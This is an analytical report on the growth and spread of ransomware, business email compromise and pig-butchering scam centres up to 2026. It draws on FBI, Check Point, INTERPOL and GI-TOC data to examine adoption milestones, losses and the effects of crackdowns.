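The number of ransomware gangs kept growing in 2022 even though attacks fell by 9%. A forecaster who tracked only attacks might have thought ransomware was nearing its limit and missed that it was still attracting new gangs.

The median gang was active for 1.36 years, or 1.76 years among the most active 30%, and only three gangs attacked in all three years. These figures are probably too low, because the study misses any activity before 2020 or after 2022 and some gangs changed their names. The study also lists three versions of LockBit as separate gangs when it measures careers. Combined, they made 129 attacks, second only to Conti's 141. LockBit, Conti and Pysa, which made 48, account for 37% of all attacks in the study.

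The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to assign each victim to an industry. They checked a tenth of the answers by hand and found 89% correct. Industrial companies suffered 239 attacks (28%), and makers and sellers of consumer goods suffered 150 (17%). Real estate, finance and technology had 93, 93 and 92, which are too close to rank given the error rate. Education had 49, of which 37 were in the United Kingdom. The study doesn't adjust these counts for the number of organisations in each industry.

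### Growth to 2026, and where it went

Check Point's worldwide counts extend the record to September 2026.

| Quarter | Victims on leak sites | Active gangs | Share of ten largest gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 57% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% |
| Q2 2026 | 2,139 | 91 | 58% |
| Q3 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

The count was 7,900 victims in 2025 and 7,091 in the first three quarters of 2026, 29% more than in the same months of 2025. The falling share of victims who pay can explain only a small part of the growth since early 2024. Even a drop from half to a fifth would raise the count by only 60%, while the actual count nearly tripled.

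In May 2026 Check Point Research described the long growth trend in ransomware victims as stabilising, but two quarters later the count was a third higher. The description was reasonable, since the total for early 2026 was lower than in the previous quarter and a year earlier. However, a single campaign by the gang Cl0p had added about 390 victims to the early 2025 figure. Without Cl0p in either period, the count rose by 5% over the year. Forecasters looking for a ceiling should first exclude such bursts.

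The number of gangs is also a loose measure of the number of adopters, because a new name may only mean that experienced offenders have moved between gangs. Of the 117 names active in the third quarter of 2026, 42 were new, but the founder of The Gentlemen had already worked with Embargo, LockBit, Medusa and Qilin.

The United States has been the main target of ransomware. Of the 2,753 incidents in 99 countries that the CyberPeace Institute (2025) collected from 2020 to 2025, 1,488 (54%) were in the United States, 175 in the United Kingdom and 141 in Australia. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the American share of victims in Check Point's data fell from 49.6% in the first quarter of 2026 to 42% in the third, when Germany had 5% and Canada and Italy 4% each.

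Check Point calls this pattern relatively stable, but the number of victims grew much faster outside the United States than inside it. Between those two quarters, American victims rose from about 1,050 to 1,190, or 13%, while victims elsewhere rose from about 1,070 to 1,640, or more than 50%. The Gentlemen may account for a quarter of the rise outside the United States. Its victim count doubled in that time, from 166 to 339, and only 13% of its victims in the first quarter were American.

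Some of the new targets are poorer countries. Costa Rica was an early example in 2022, when attacks by Conti and Hive crippled its public administration and the government declared an emergency. In early 2026 Thailand entered Check Point's ten most affected countries for the first time, and a gang called The Gentlemen claimed 53% of the Thai victims. The gang had a stock of about 14,700 firewalls (devices that guard a network's edge) that it had already broken into, many of them in Asia and Latin America. LockBit accounted for 37% of victims in Mexico and 31% in Brazil.

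These national counts are small. Thailand had about 34 victims in the quarter, so one gang's stock of stolen access could move it up or down the list. South Korea appeared in the top ten in 2025 after Qilin attacked 30 of its financial organisations, but had dropped out by early 2026. The growth in poorer countries is real, but it is too recent and depends on too few gangs to support a forecast for any single country.

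Ransomware gangs are much more geographically concentrated than their targets. The CyberPeace Institute linked 168 of 290 gangs to a country, 112 of them (67%) to Russia, though this does not imply that they work for the state. Of the 22 links it made with high confidence, based on court decisions, police operations or official statements, 11 were to Russia. Most of the other links rest on weaker clues, such as the language of a ransom note, and the institute counts gangs linked only to the wider group of former Soviet states as Russian. Russia is the leading source on either basis, but half is a safer estimate of its share than two thirds.

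### Industries

Sources disagree about which industries are hit most often because they collect different cases. Check Point put business services first in the third quarter of 2026, with 34% of victims, and industrial manufacturing and consumer goods at 13% each. NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2025) put industrial companies first in October 2025, with 28% of attacks. The CyberPeace Institute ranks healthcare first, followed by public administration and education. It has paid particular attention to attacks on hospitals and civil society since 2020, so its sample probably contains more of them.

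Gangs often attack whoever uses a vulnerable product. Business services firms made up 53.5% of Cl0p's victims in early 2026, which Check Point attributes to the customer base of the Oracle business software that the gang had exploited. Akira seems to choose its victims more deliberately. Manufacturing and consumer goods companies, which lose money every hour a production line stands still, made up 41.7% of its victims, compared with 25.1% for all gangs. A forecast by industry therefore needs to identify both the companies that use software offenders can break into and those that a shutdown would hurt most.

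### Takedowns and unpaid ransoms

Ransomware has kept growing even after police shut down individual gangs. In the Australian institute's data, NetWalker fell from 35 attacks in 2020 to 2 in 2021 after an American operation against it, and Egregor fell from 25 to none after arrests in Ukraine. Total attacks in the four countries still rose by 55% in 2021, as other gangs expanded and new ones appeared.

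The operation against LockBit in February 2024 is a better test because LockBit had been responsible for 20–30% of all leak-site victims. Police seized its infrastructure and data and arrested several people. By the third quarter of 2025, the worldwide count of leak-site victims was 63% higher than in the quarter of the takedown, and the number of active gangs had risen from 51 to 85. LockBit's affiliates could join other gangs. LockBit relaunched in September 2025 and posted 163 victims in early 2026, but its count fell in each later quarter and it left the top ten. The takedown thus did lasting damage to LockBit, but there was no lasting fall in the total number of victims. Leak-site counts cannot show whether the total would have been even higher without the takedown.

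There are also signs of displacement. More than half of LockBit's victims were American before the takedown, but by early 2026 21% were, and Italy, Brazil and Turkey accounted for much of the difference. Check Point's analysts suspect the gang is avoiding countries that pursue it, but they don't rule out that it simply attracted affiliates from elsewhere.

Victims' refusal to pay may limit ransomware more than arrests do. Nearly 80% of the incidents Coveware handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. The average payment fell by 45% from the previous quarter to about $1 million, while the median rose by 167% to $400,000. Davison repeats these payment figures from Check Point's report, so they are not a second measurement. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 technology and security leaders whose organisations had been attacked, found that median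 payments had dropped over the year. Coveware's median comes from the few clients who paid in one quarter, so a single jump is weak evidence of a trend.

So far, the number of victims has risen as income per victim has fallen. Some gangs now steal data without encrypting it, which takes less work, so counts of "ransomware" include a growing number of attacks without encryption. Victims whose systems still work have less reason to pay for a promise to delete stolen data, and Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption because it brings in money more reliably.

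## Business email compromise as a reference case

Ransomware did not pay well until gangs could use Bitcoin. Business email compromise relies on ordinary bank transfers, which made up 86% of the payments that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Its offenders could therefore collect money from the start, but they lacked a steady supply of accounts to receive it.

### How the fraud works

Offenders first choose a company and find out who there can send money. They can get job titles and travel plans from company websites, and some send emails asking for the missing details. When the FBI published *Business E-mail Compromise* (2015), investigators largely didn't know how offenders picked their victims, though some companies had suffered a ransomware infection immediately before the fraud.

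The offenders then either imitate a mailbox, which requires only an address that looks like the real one, or take one over, which requires a password. They can often get the password by sending the user to a fake login page.

The offenders then send a payment instruction, which has three common forms. They may pose as a supplier and send new bank details shortly before a company pays a regular invoice. They may pose as the chief executive and tell someone in finance to make an urgent transfer. Or they may use an employee's hacked personal mailbox to send invoices to that employee's business contacts. They ask for an amount close to what the company normally pays, and often write while the executive is travelling and hard to reach.

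The money goes to an account held by a money mule, a person who moves stolen money for someone else, sometimes without knowing it is stolen. The mule quickly passes it on, usually to a bank abroad.

### The four milestones

| Milestone | Date for business email compromise | Doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|
| First documented case | About 2009, the start of the complaint data in which the FBI found all three forms | Invoice frauds by fax and letter are older |
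| First sale as a service | About 2017, when a seller called W3LL appeared | Offenders could buy hacked mailboxes earlier |
| Victims on three continents | 2014 at the latest, with victims in 45 countries besides the United States | Probably some years earlier |
| Own category in official statistics | October 2013, when IC3 began a separate count | Little |

W3LL started with a tool for sending bulk email and later sold about 500 offenders kits for breaking into companies' Microsoft 365 accounts. By then, business email compromise had been in official statistics for several years. A forecaster who treated the first sale of criminal tools as an early warning would have had useful notice of the growth of ransomware but not of business email compromise, because offenders had little need to buy anything before they started.

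### Complaints and losses

In the first 14 months that IC3 counted business email compromise separately, to 1 December 2014, it recorded 2,126 victims and $215 million in losses. The table continues the count by calendar year. Its losses for 2014 to 2017 come from WeLiveSecurity (2018), its 2018 figures from eWeek, and its later figures from the FBI's annual reports, including the *2024 IC3 Annual Report*.

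| Year | Complaints | Losses ($ million) | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | 226 | – |
| 2015 | 7,838 | 246 | $31,000 |
| 2016 | 12,000 | 360 | $30,000 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | 676 | $43,000 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | over 1,200 | about $60,000 |
| 2019 | 23,775 | 1,777 | $75,000 |
| 2020 | 19,369 | 1,867 | $96,000 |
| 2021 | 19,954 | 2,396 | $120,000 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | 2,742 | $126,000 |
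| 2023 | 21,489 | 2,947 | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | 2,770 | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | 3,047 | $123,000 |

Complaints of business email compromise tripled between 2015 and 2019 and have changed little since. The 2025 count is only 4% above the 2019 count. Losses kept rising until 2023 because the average loss more than quadrupled. Complaints grew by 30% in 2018. A forecaster who assumed that rate would continue would have predicted nearly 100,000 complaints for 2024, more than four times the actual number.

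Complaints of business email compromise rose by 16% in 2025, but complaints to IC3 of every kind rose by 17%, so this fraud's share stayed at 2.5%. The rise is therefore weak evidence of a new wave, whether driven by AI or not. The breakdown by age is even more misleading, because about 79% of complainants gave their age in 2025, up from 57% in 2024. As a result, recorded complaints grew far faster in every adult age group than in total: by 76% among people in their thirties, 73% among people in their forties, and 38% among people over 60.

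Changes in definition affect the early years most. The FBI at first counted business email compromise separately from "email account compromise", the same fraud against individuals, and its *2015 Internet Crime Report* still treats them as two topics. The bureau merged them because the methods had grown so alike, according to its *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, and the 2016 figure already covers both. Some of the 53% rise in complaints between 2015 and 2016 may therefore come from the merger. The 2015 losses are also uncertain, since Threatpost's *Cybercrime Hit Businesses Hardest in 2015, says IC3 Report* gives $263 million and WeLiveSecurity gives $246 million.

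The FBI has also published much larger totals. Cloudmark's *$263 million in losses from Business Email Compromise* compares two of them: more than $740 million for October 2013 to August 2015, and more than $2.3 billion for October 2013 to February 2016. Taken at face value, these totals imply that companies lost over $1.5 billion in six months. Complaints for all of 2015 came to only about $250 million, so the second total must cover much more than the first. The "5 billion dollars" in the title of the FBI's later notice includes attempted as well as completed transfers, and draws on reports from foreign police and banks. Forecasters should never join these totals to the yearly series.

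Krebs on Security (2017) put the likely true loss for 2016 at around $2.4 billion by assuming that complaints covered only 15% of losses. The 15% is the FBI's estimate of the share of American victims of internet fraud of all kinds who report it, according to Ausick (2017), *Internet Crime Cost Americans $1.3 Billion in 2016*. A company that has lost $500,000 to a fraudulent transfer has more reason to call the FBI than someone whose online purchase never arrived, so $2.4 billion is probably too high.

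### Who took it up

Many of the early offenders came from advance-fee fraud, in which a stranger promises the victim a large sum and asks for a payment to release it. Nigerian groups ran this fraud by letter and fax in the 1980s and by email from the 1990s. People still call it "419" after a section of the Nigerian criminal code. These groups were used to writing to strangers in English, and they had contacts abroad who could open bank accounts.

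Business email compromise offered advance-fee fraudsters far more money for similar work. In 2025 the average loss reported to IC3 was about $20,000 for advance-fee fraud, a sixth of the average for business email compromise. The older frauds also supplied accounts for moving the stolen money. The FBI noted in 2015 that victims of romance, lottery, job and rental scams, most of them in the United States, were receiving money stolen from companies and passing it on.

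West Africa has remained prominent in business email compromise. INTERPOL reports that the main African groups are based there and are expanding rapidly into Eastern and Southern Africa. Agari, a company that sells protection against this fraud, reported in 2020 that about half of the offenders it had traced were in Nigeria and a quarter were in the United States. It found them by answering their emails, so it would have missed more careful offenders.

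Other people took up the method early. Between 2013 and 2015 a Lithuanian, Evaldas Rimasauskas, got more than $120 million from Google and Facebook by registering a company in Latvia with the same name as one of their Asian hardware suppliers and sending forged invoices. In 2020 Agari described Cosmic Lynx, a Russian group that wrote to senior executives in 46 countries, often posing as a lawyer handling a confidential takeover. The New York indictment of November 2026 describes a similar fraud that used generated voices and faces to impersonate executives and lawyers.

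### Who paid

The companies in the FBI's 2015 notice bought or sold goods such as textiles, furniture, food and medicines, and many paid foreign suppliers. Over the next few years, offenders began targeting other people who send large sums on emailed instructions.

In 2016 some offenders began asking companies for employees' tax forms, which they could use for identity theft, according to Security Affairs' *Reading the 2016 Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) report*. Complaints about these requests may involve no direct loss, which lowers the average loss per complaint. By 2017 offenders were also targeting property sales, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A home buyer may make one very large transfer in a lifetime, to a lawyer or title company they hardly know, and has no finance department to check it. In 2018 the FBI warned that offenders were also changing the bank accounts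 that employers paid wages into, most often in education, healthcare and air transport.

Universities, charities and public bodies lost money to the original form of the fraud. In 2017 MacEwan University in Canada sent 11.8 million Canadian dollars to offenders after staff accepted new bank details for a building contractor. The American branch of Save the Children lost about $1 million the same year to false invoices for solar panels in Pakistan. In 2023 a Massachusetts workers' union transferred $6.4 million after receiving an email that seemed to come from its investment manager.

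The order in which these targets appeared is fairly clear, but their relative size is not, because the FBI does not break down complaints of this fraud by industry.

The number of countries with victims of business email compromise rose from 45 in late 2014 to over 100 by 2018, according to Trend Micro's *FBI: BEC Losses in 2017 Shot Up to Over US$675 Million*. The company, which sells email security, also predicted global losses of more than $9 billion in 2018. Nobody can check this forecast because it does not specify which count of losses to compare it with.

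In 2024 and 2025, business email compromise was the fraud that member countries most often reported to INTERPOL, with most reports coming from Asia, the Pacific and Europe. Crimes that move money abroad are overrepresented in these reports, since police mostly turn to INTERPOL for cross-border cases.

### What held it back

Business email compromise takes so little technical skill that access to software was never likely to limit it. An offender doesn't need malware, and a lookalike address costs a few dollars. Bank accounts to receive the money are harder to get, because each requires a real or convincingly false identity. An account also stops being useful once the bank notices the fraud.

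A 2025 case suggests how tight the supply of accounts for receiving stolen money can be. In March, a person buying a property in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, on instructions that seemed to come from the title company. The FBI had the account frozen. Its owner was the victim of another scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank queried the transfer and the Oregon bank recalled it. The offenders either didn't know about the freeze or had nowhere else to send the money.

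A shortage of bank accounts would also help explain why complaints stopped growing after 2019 while the average loss kept rising. If offenders can send unlimited emails but have few accounts, they gain more by seeking larger payments than more victims. The same pattern could appear if companies had learned to catch small, clumsy attempts, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the FBI's figures.

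Offenders also need to write convincingly in the victim's language. The FBI described the emails in 2015 as well worded and specific to the business. A romance scammer can explain odd phrasing by claiming to be a foreigner, but an offender impersonating a finance director has to sound like that director. Offenders who have taken over a mailbox can copy from real messages, so writing skill matters most for those who only imitate its address.

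The evidence that language limited the spread of business email compromise is indirect. In IC3's first count, American victims lost an average of $150,000 and victims in other countries lost an average of $38,000, which is consistent with offenders working best in English. But foreign victims had little reason to complain to an American agency, and those who did may not have been typical. Language models now remove much of any such limit, but offenders still need bank accounts to receive the money.

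### Recalling the money

A victim who notices quickly can sometimes stop a bank transfer. The victim's bank asks the receiving bank to return the money. In the United States, IC3's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, also asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved, the team tries to follow it to the next account. For transfers abroad, it works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign police. The FBI calls this procedure the Financial Fraud Kill Chain.

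| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,020 | 3,900 |
| Money at risk | $848 million | $1,164 million |
| Money frozen | $562 million | $679 million |
| Share frozen | 66% | 58% |

Business email compromise once accounted for most of these cases, but in 2025 the team handled more cases of fake technical support and hijacked bank accounts. A hijacked account can produce 50 or more transfers to different banks at once, so the lower share frozen in 2025 is not evidence that business email compromise offenders are moving money faster.

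The success rate is high partly because the team gets the cases most likely to succeed. The procedure does limit the crime, but it isn't applied to most of the stolen money. Even if every case in 2025 had been business email compromise, the team would have handled only 16% of that year's complaints about the crime, and the frozen money would equal 22% of the losses. Freezing money is also only a first step towards returning it.

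Acting quickly helps victims recover their money, although some have more time than they might expect. In one of the FBI's examples from 2024, home buyers noticed the fraud two days after wiring $956,342 and got nearly all of it back. In another, an American bank froze $5.1 million of the $6.7 million sent to it from Singapore, but the rest had been transferred to Spain and China as soon as it arrived.

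INTERPOL runs a similar system, called I-GRIP, which handled more than 1,000 requests a year in 2024 and 2025. In July 2024 a Singapore commodity firm sent $42 million to a false supplier's account in Timor-Leste and discovered the fraud four days later. Police still found $39 million in the account.

Offenders can respond by using banks in more places. In 2015 the FBI named China and Hong Kong as the usual destinations for the stolen money. In 2024 Hong Kong still led with 3,043 reported fraudulent wires, followed by Vietnam, Mexico, the Philippines, India and mainland China. In 2025 the busiest destination received 1,858, and the next four each received more than 1,500. The 2024 and 2025 counts cover every kind of fraud, so they are only weak evidence of displacement in business email compromise.

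### Police operations

Joint operations have recovered less than recalls. Operation WireWire in 2018 led to 74 arrests and the recovery of about $14 million. Operation reWired in 2019 led to 281 arrests, including 167 in Nigeria and 74 in the United States. In that operation, police and banks stopped or recovered about $118 million, or 7% of that year's reported losses.

Complaints then fell by 19% in 2020, the largest drop in the series, though losses still rose by 5%. The arrests may have contributed to the drop, but the pandemic disrupted business payments in the same months.

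More recent operations cover many crimes, so their effect on business email compromise is impossible to measure. Operation Serengeti 2.0, which ran in 19 African countries from June to August 2025, led to 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million, but it also targeted ransomware and other online fraud.

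## Pig-butchering scams as a reference case

A shortage of bank accounts probably limited business email compromise. Pig-butchering scams need a different scarce resource, labour, because someone has to write to each victim for weeks. Offenders got it by putting hundreds or thousands of workers in one place, many of them against their will.

### How the scam works

The fraud researcher Han divides the scam into three stages: hunting, raising and killing. Workers message many phone numbers and social media accounts and pursue the few people who answer. Over the following weeks they pose as a possible partner, or as a friend with money and good contacts. Eventually they recommend a fake investment on a website or app that the offenders control.

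*An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024) explains that victims can often withdraw some money at first, which makes the platform look genuine. After a larger payment, the platform blocks withdrawals and blames a technical fault, or disappears. In a 2024 case that Han describes, a woman in Connecticut used a dating site and met a man who claimed to be a widower with two children. Within two months they were discussing cryptocurrency. She sent $40,000, received screenshots of huge profits, and eventually lost nearly $1 million.

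Traditional romance fraudsters ask for financial help and can keep asking for years. In a pig-butchering scam, the victim expects a profit, so the sums grow faster and the scam may be over in a few months. Many offenders prefer payment in USDT, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. As with bitcoin ransoms, the victim's bank cannot recall the payment.

Most victims are private individuals, so a breakdown by industry is of little use here. Employers can still lose money when an employee is scammed. In 2023, for example, a Kansas banker embezzled $47 million from his own bank to cover his losses.

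Victims are hard to find in public data. Acharya and Holz collected 771,245 social media posts and could confirm only 146 victims among the people who wrote them. They found far more in two databases of scam reports and in news stories, with combined losses of over $521 million. The average loss is between $147,000 and $212,000 per victim, depending on whether each account in the databases or each report is counted as one victim. Both averages are probably too high for victims in general, since people with small losses are less likely to file a report or appear in the news.

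### The scam centre

The largest scam centres are compounds in Southeast Asia. *Compound Crime* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes them in a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organisation based in Geneva. Workers sit at rows of computers for 12 hours or more a day, sometimes at night to match the scam victims' time zone. They sleep in crowded dormitories behind barbed wire and guarded gates, which serve mainly to keep them in. Managers beat or torture people who miss their targets or try to leave. Some workers came knowingly and a few earn well, so a compound's headcount overstates the number of trafficking victims.

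*A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) reports that KK Park, in Myanmar near the Thai border, covered 210 hectares and held about 30,000 people in November 2024. Separate companies managed its six zones, where scam groups rented or bought space. A group could therefore start defrauding people without building a dormitory, hiring guards or making a deal with the local militia, because its landlord had already done these things.

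*A World of Deceit* also covers smaller centres in four parts of the world.

| Type of centre | Some places where it occurs | Advantage for offenders | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Colombia, Russia, South Africa | Captive workforce, guards who share the proceeds | Basic equipment, few foreign languages |
| Flat, house or small office | Nigeria, Türkiye, Brazil | Cheap, discreet, quick to abandon | Harder to expand to new languages and victims |
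| Large office or compound | Cambodia, Myanmar, Georgia | Big workforce with specialised departments | Conspicuous, so it needs powerful protectors |

Amerhauser and Goodwin name six conditions that help scam centres grow: links to a wider network, technology they can buy, ways to launder money, political protection, a supply of workers, and poor cooperation between governments. They asked GI-TOC's 15 regional observatories where the problem was worst, then commissioned ten case studies that included interviews with police, prosecutors, former prisoners and people who had worked in centres. These methods are useful for learning how centres operate but poorly suited to counting them, and a country may be missing from the map only because nobody studied it. The map also covers more than pig-butchering. The Colombian prisoners, for example, mostly run simpler telephone frauds.

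### The four milestones

| Milestone | Date for pig-butchering scams | Doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|
| First documented case | 2019 at the latest, in China | Online fraud against Chinese speakers is older |
| First sale as a service | 2021 at the latest, on the marketplace Huione Guarantee | Offenders could probably buy some of the same services earlier |
| Victims on three continents | 2021 at the latest | Early victims outside Asia may not have known the name of the scam |
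| Own category in official statistics | 2021, the first year with a separate FBI total for cryptocurrency investment fraud | The total includes other fake investments |

The scam began to attract attention in China around 2019, so the first victims probably lost their money in the late 2010s. By October 2021, the security company Sophos was describing victims in Europe and the United States who had lost money through fake trading apps of a kind it had first seen in Asia. Academic work was slower to recognize this spread. *Persuasive Schemes for Financial Exploitation in Online Romance Scam*, published online in March 2022, still presented the scam as aimed mainly at Chinese speakers. Its data came from a Chinese question-and-answer site and four Chinese police reports, which were very unlikely to include other victims.

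Pig-butchering scams took about two years to get from the first milestone to the other three, while ransomware took 24 years to get from the AIDS disk to CryptoLocker. If the scam started a few years before anyone wrote about it, the interval was perhaps five years, which is still short. Its inventors did not have to wait because cryptocurrency, dating apps and romance fraud already existed, as did an online gambling industry in Southeast Asia with offices, staff and money launderers.

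The FBI's annual reports show what followed in the United States.

| Year | Losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.91 | – |
| 2022 | 2.57 | +183% |
| 2023 | 3.96 | +54% |
| 2024 | 5.8 | +46% |
| 2025 | 7.2 | +24% |

Losses have grown by a fairly steady $1.4–1.8 billion a year. A steady yearly increase always gives a falling percentage growth rate, so the fall in that rate every year doesn't by itself show that losses are near a ceiling. The figures fit the steep middle of an adoption curve as well as they fit the point where it starts to level off.

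Two other US totals for 2023 are easy to confuse with this series. Acharya and Holz quote $4.57 billion for investment fraud of every kind. PYMNTS's *UN Warns Southeast Asian Cybercriminals Are Going Global* gives more than $5.6 billion for cryptocurrency scams of every kind. Comparing that second figure with the $5.8 billion for 2024 would misleadingly suggest that growth had almost stopped.

### Victims, workers and centres

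"Pig-butchering has spread to Africa" could mean that Africans are losing money to the scams, that traffickers are recruiting there, or that scam centres have opened there. These have happened at different times and for different reasons.

| | Around 2019 | By 2021 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Mainly Chinese speakers | Also Americans and Europeans | People on every inhabited continent |
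| Workers | Mainly Chinese speakers | Also trafficked people from other Asian countries | People from at least 66 countries |
| Centres | China and Southeast Asia | Mainly Southeast Asia | Also Africa, the Middle East and South America |

Offenders can find victims in a new country faster than they can recruit workers or open a scam centre there, because they need only an internet connection and a shared language to reach victims. Workers need a passport, a flight and a believable job offer. A centre needs premises, reliable power and somebody influential enough to keep the police away, and its operators have to find these again in each new country.

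The count of 66 countries comes from INTERPOL (2025), which reviewed the previous five years of relevant notices, the alerts it circulates to police forces. In those notices, traffickers had taken 74% of the victims to Southeast Asia. About 90% of the people who arranged the trafficking were Asian, so the recruiters' origins had changed much less than those of the people they recruited.

A five-year average hides recent change. Suppose the notices recorded the same number of trafficking victims each year, and 90% of them went to Southeast Asia in the first three years and 50% in the last two. The average would be 74%, but a forecaster should start from 50%. INTERPOL did not publish the yearly figures with its announcement. The notices also omit cases that no police force brought to INTERPOL and people who took the job willingly.

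Later counts are higher. Amerhauser and Goodwin give at least 75 countries in March 2026, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gave at least 80 in July, as McPherson reported for Reuters. The apparent rise is hard to interpret because the later counts cover only Southeast Asia, and UNODC's includes anyone identified in a compound. A cumulative count also cannot fall, and one person from a new country is enough to raise it. Changes in whom the centres try to hire are more informative. According to McPherson, they now advertise for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish and Norwegian, which suggests where the operators expect to find their next victims. If AI translation replaces these recruits, the adverts will become a weaker clue.

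The best-known figure for the workforce, 300,000, is unclear in a different way, because sources use it to count different groups. In *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing* (Shelton, 2026), the head of the UN's migration agency uses it for people now caught up in the centres. Amerhauser and Goodwin use it for the total number of people traffickers have lured into centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. If people leave and others replace them, the two counts could differ by hundreds of thousands. Researchers can't use the figure to establish a trend until they know which group it refers to.

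Most of the evidence for centres outside Southeast Asia comes from raids. In late 2023 Peruvian authorities rescued more than 40 Malaysians whom a Taiwanese gang had trafficked there, according to Africanews (2025). In 2024 police in Namibia closed a centre where 88 young people were being forced to work. Reuters reported that UNODC has also documented centres in Zambia, Angola and Georgia. A raid shows only that a centre had opened by that date, and it may have been running for years. Countries whose police never raid centres will appear to have none.

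### What happens after a crackdown

Chinese-speaking gambling operators had been moving to Southeast Asia since China acted against casinos at home in the 2000s. In 2019 China pressed its neighbours to help stop cross-border online gambling, and Cambodia banned it from 2020. Many Chinese workers then went home, according to Global Voices (2022), leaving the operators short of staff. The pandemic emptied the casinos and hotels at about the same time. Operators turned to fraud, and traffickers brought in people from other countries to replace the workers who had left. The displacement was partly a change of method and workforce in existing buildings.

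Cambodian police raided compounds in the coastal city of Sihanoukville in 2022. The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia's 'Scamdemic'* (September 2023) quotes Jeremy Douglas of UNODC as saying that crackdowns in Cambodia and the Philippines had caused "a partial displacement", with groups moving to remote border areas along the Mekong. On this account, the groups that moved did so within about a year of the raids and stayed in the same region.

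Some scammers may have moved as far as Nigeria after a ban in the Philippines. Scam centres there used licensed offshore gaming companies, which ran online casinos for foreigners, as a front. In July 2024 the government announced that it would ban these companies and gave them until the end of the year to close. In December, Nigerian police arrested 792 people in a building in Lagos, including 148 Chinese and 40 Filipinos. An expert told Amerhauser and Goodwin that some of the Asian suspects might have come from the Philippines because of the ban.

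Five months is little time to rent a building on another continent, equip it and recruit about 600 local workers. Filipinos made up only 5% of those arrested, and the Chinese suspects could have come from anywhere. Many gaming companies in the Philippines were also still open in December. But Philippine police had been raiding centres since 2023, so some operators may have left well before the ban. Checking the lease on the Lagos building would help, because if it began before July 2024, the announcement of the ban cannot have been the reason for opening there. Until somebody checks, the case shows only that a link is possible and gives no reliable estimate of how long operators take to move after a crackdown.

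Scam compounds' short moves are much better documented than their moves to another continent. Amerhauser and Thill found that compounds often close for a while, shift to smaller premises or cross the nearest border. In Laos, centres that used to cluster in one special economic zone have appeared in the capital and in another province. When governments cut illegal cross-border internet cables, operators switched to Starlink's satellite service, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A forecaster should expect a crackdown to affect nearby areas within months.

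Freed workers can also spread the crime. China indicted more than 78,000 people whom it had brought home in 2024. A criminal record shuts them out of legitimate jobs, and some now run small scam centres, according to Amerhauser and Goodwin. Some Indians who returned from Southeast Asia have also gone back to fraud. How many do so is unknown, but the crime can spread even if only a handful of workers from a centre of 5,000 become managers elsewhere.

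### Marketplaces that supply the centres

A new group needs phone numbers, scripts, a fake trading platform, software to keep track of victims, workers and a way to launder cryptocurrency. It can buy nearly all of this. Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace based in Cambodia, handled more than $24 billion in transactions in its first four years, starting in 2021, according to OCCRP's *Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High*. That total isn't a measure of income from fraud, because the same laundered money can be counted each time it passes through another account.

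For a fee, the marketplace held the buyer's deposit until the seller delivered, so two offenders who had never met could do business without trusting each other. This guarantee removed much of the distrust that slows the spread of criminal tools. Telegram shut the marketplace's channels in May 2025, and many traders moved to a similar marketplace called Tudou Guarantee.

Such services also make it cheaper to enter a new target country. GI-TOC found a list of 100,000 German phone numbers on sale for as little as €5, while full identity packages for 100,000 people cost €500,000, or €5 per person. A group can therefore try out a country for almost nothing and buy the expensive data only if the first calls go well. Rogers thought this ease of trial would speed adoption.

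Delphine Schantz, the head of UNODC's regional office, compares the scam industry to corporate franchising, with departments for laundering, trafficking and data that any centre can use. UN News (2026) reports that the centres recently raided in the Philippines and Cambodia each turned out to be a small part of a larger criminal infrastructure. Police who close a centre leave its suppliers in business, and those suppliers have a strong incentive to help the next one open. OCCRP notes that criminals outside Southeast Asia can use the same marketplaces.

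UNODC drew evidence for its October 2024 study from these markets, mapping thousands of online groups, forums and marketplaces where offenders advertise (UNODC, 2024). This gives it a much earlier view than police records would, but the adverts may exaggerate because they are written to impress buyers.

Protection is harder to buy online. In Ukraine, scam centres reportedly pay police $10,000–15,000 a month for it. Senior guards in Colombian prisons take about half the proceeds. In Georgia, people interviewed by GI-TOC thought corrupt officials had helped set up many of the centres. GI-TOC's *Scam Centres* (2026) stresses that centres are easy to copy because they need no smuggling route and face little competition for territory. But each new centre still depends on a local arrangement with officials, which may collapse when those officials change.

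### Did enforcement spread the industry?

The Diplomat (2025) reported that the syndicates were expanding within and beyond Southeast Asia in response to crackdowns. The UNODC account behind this report was more cautious. In UNODC's announcement (2025), Benedikt Hofmann, then the office's acting regional representative, attributed the expansion to both "natural expansion" as the industry grows and "hedging" in case disruption in Southeast Asia gets worse. Hedging means opening a second site before losing the first, so a group can hedge even if police have never targeted it.

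The old hubs did not shrink as new ones opened, at least up to 2025, as they should have if enforcement were the main cause of the spread. KK Park held 30,000 people more than a year after Douglas described the displacement from Cambodia, and researchers have since identified more than 200 compounds in Cambodia itself. Some of the distant centres also opened too early for the best-known crackdowns to explain them. The Peruvian rescue came months before the Philippine ban. In Georgia, a large investment-fraud centre called the Morgan Group opened in 2018 with links to a network in Ukraine, and police pressure in Southeast Asia played no part in its opening.

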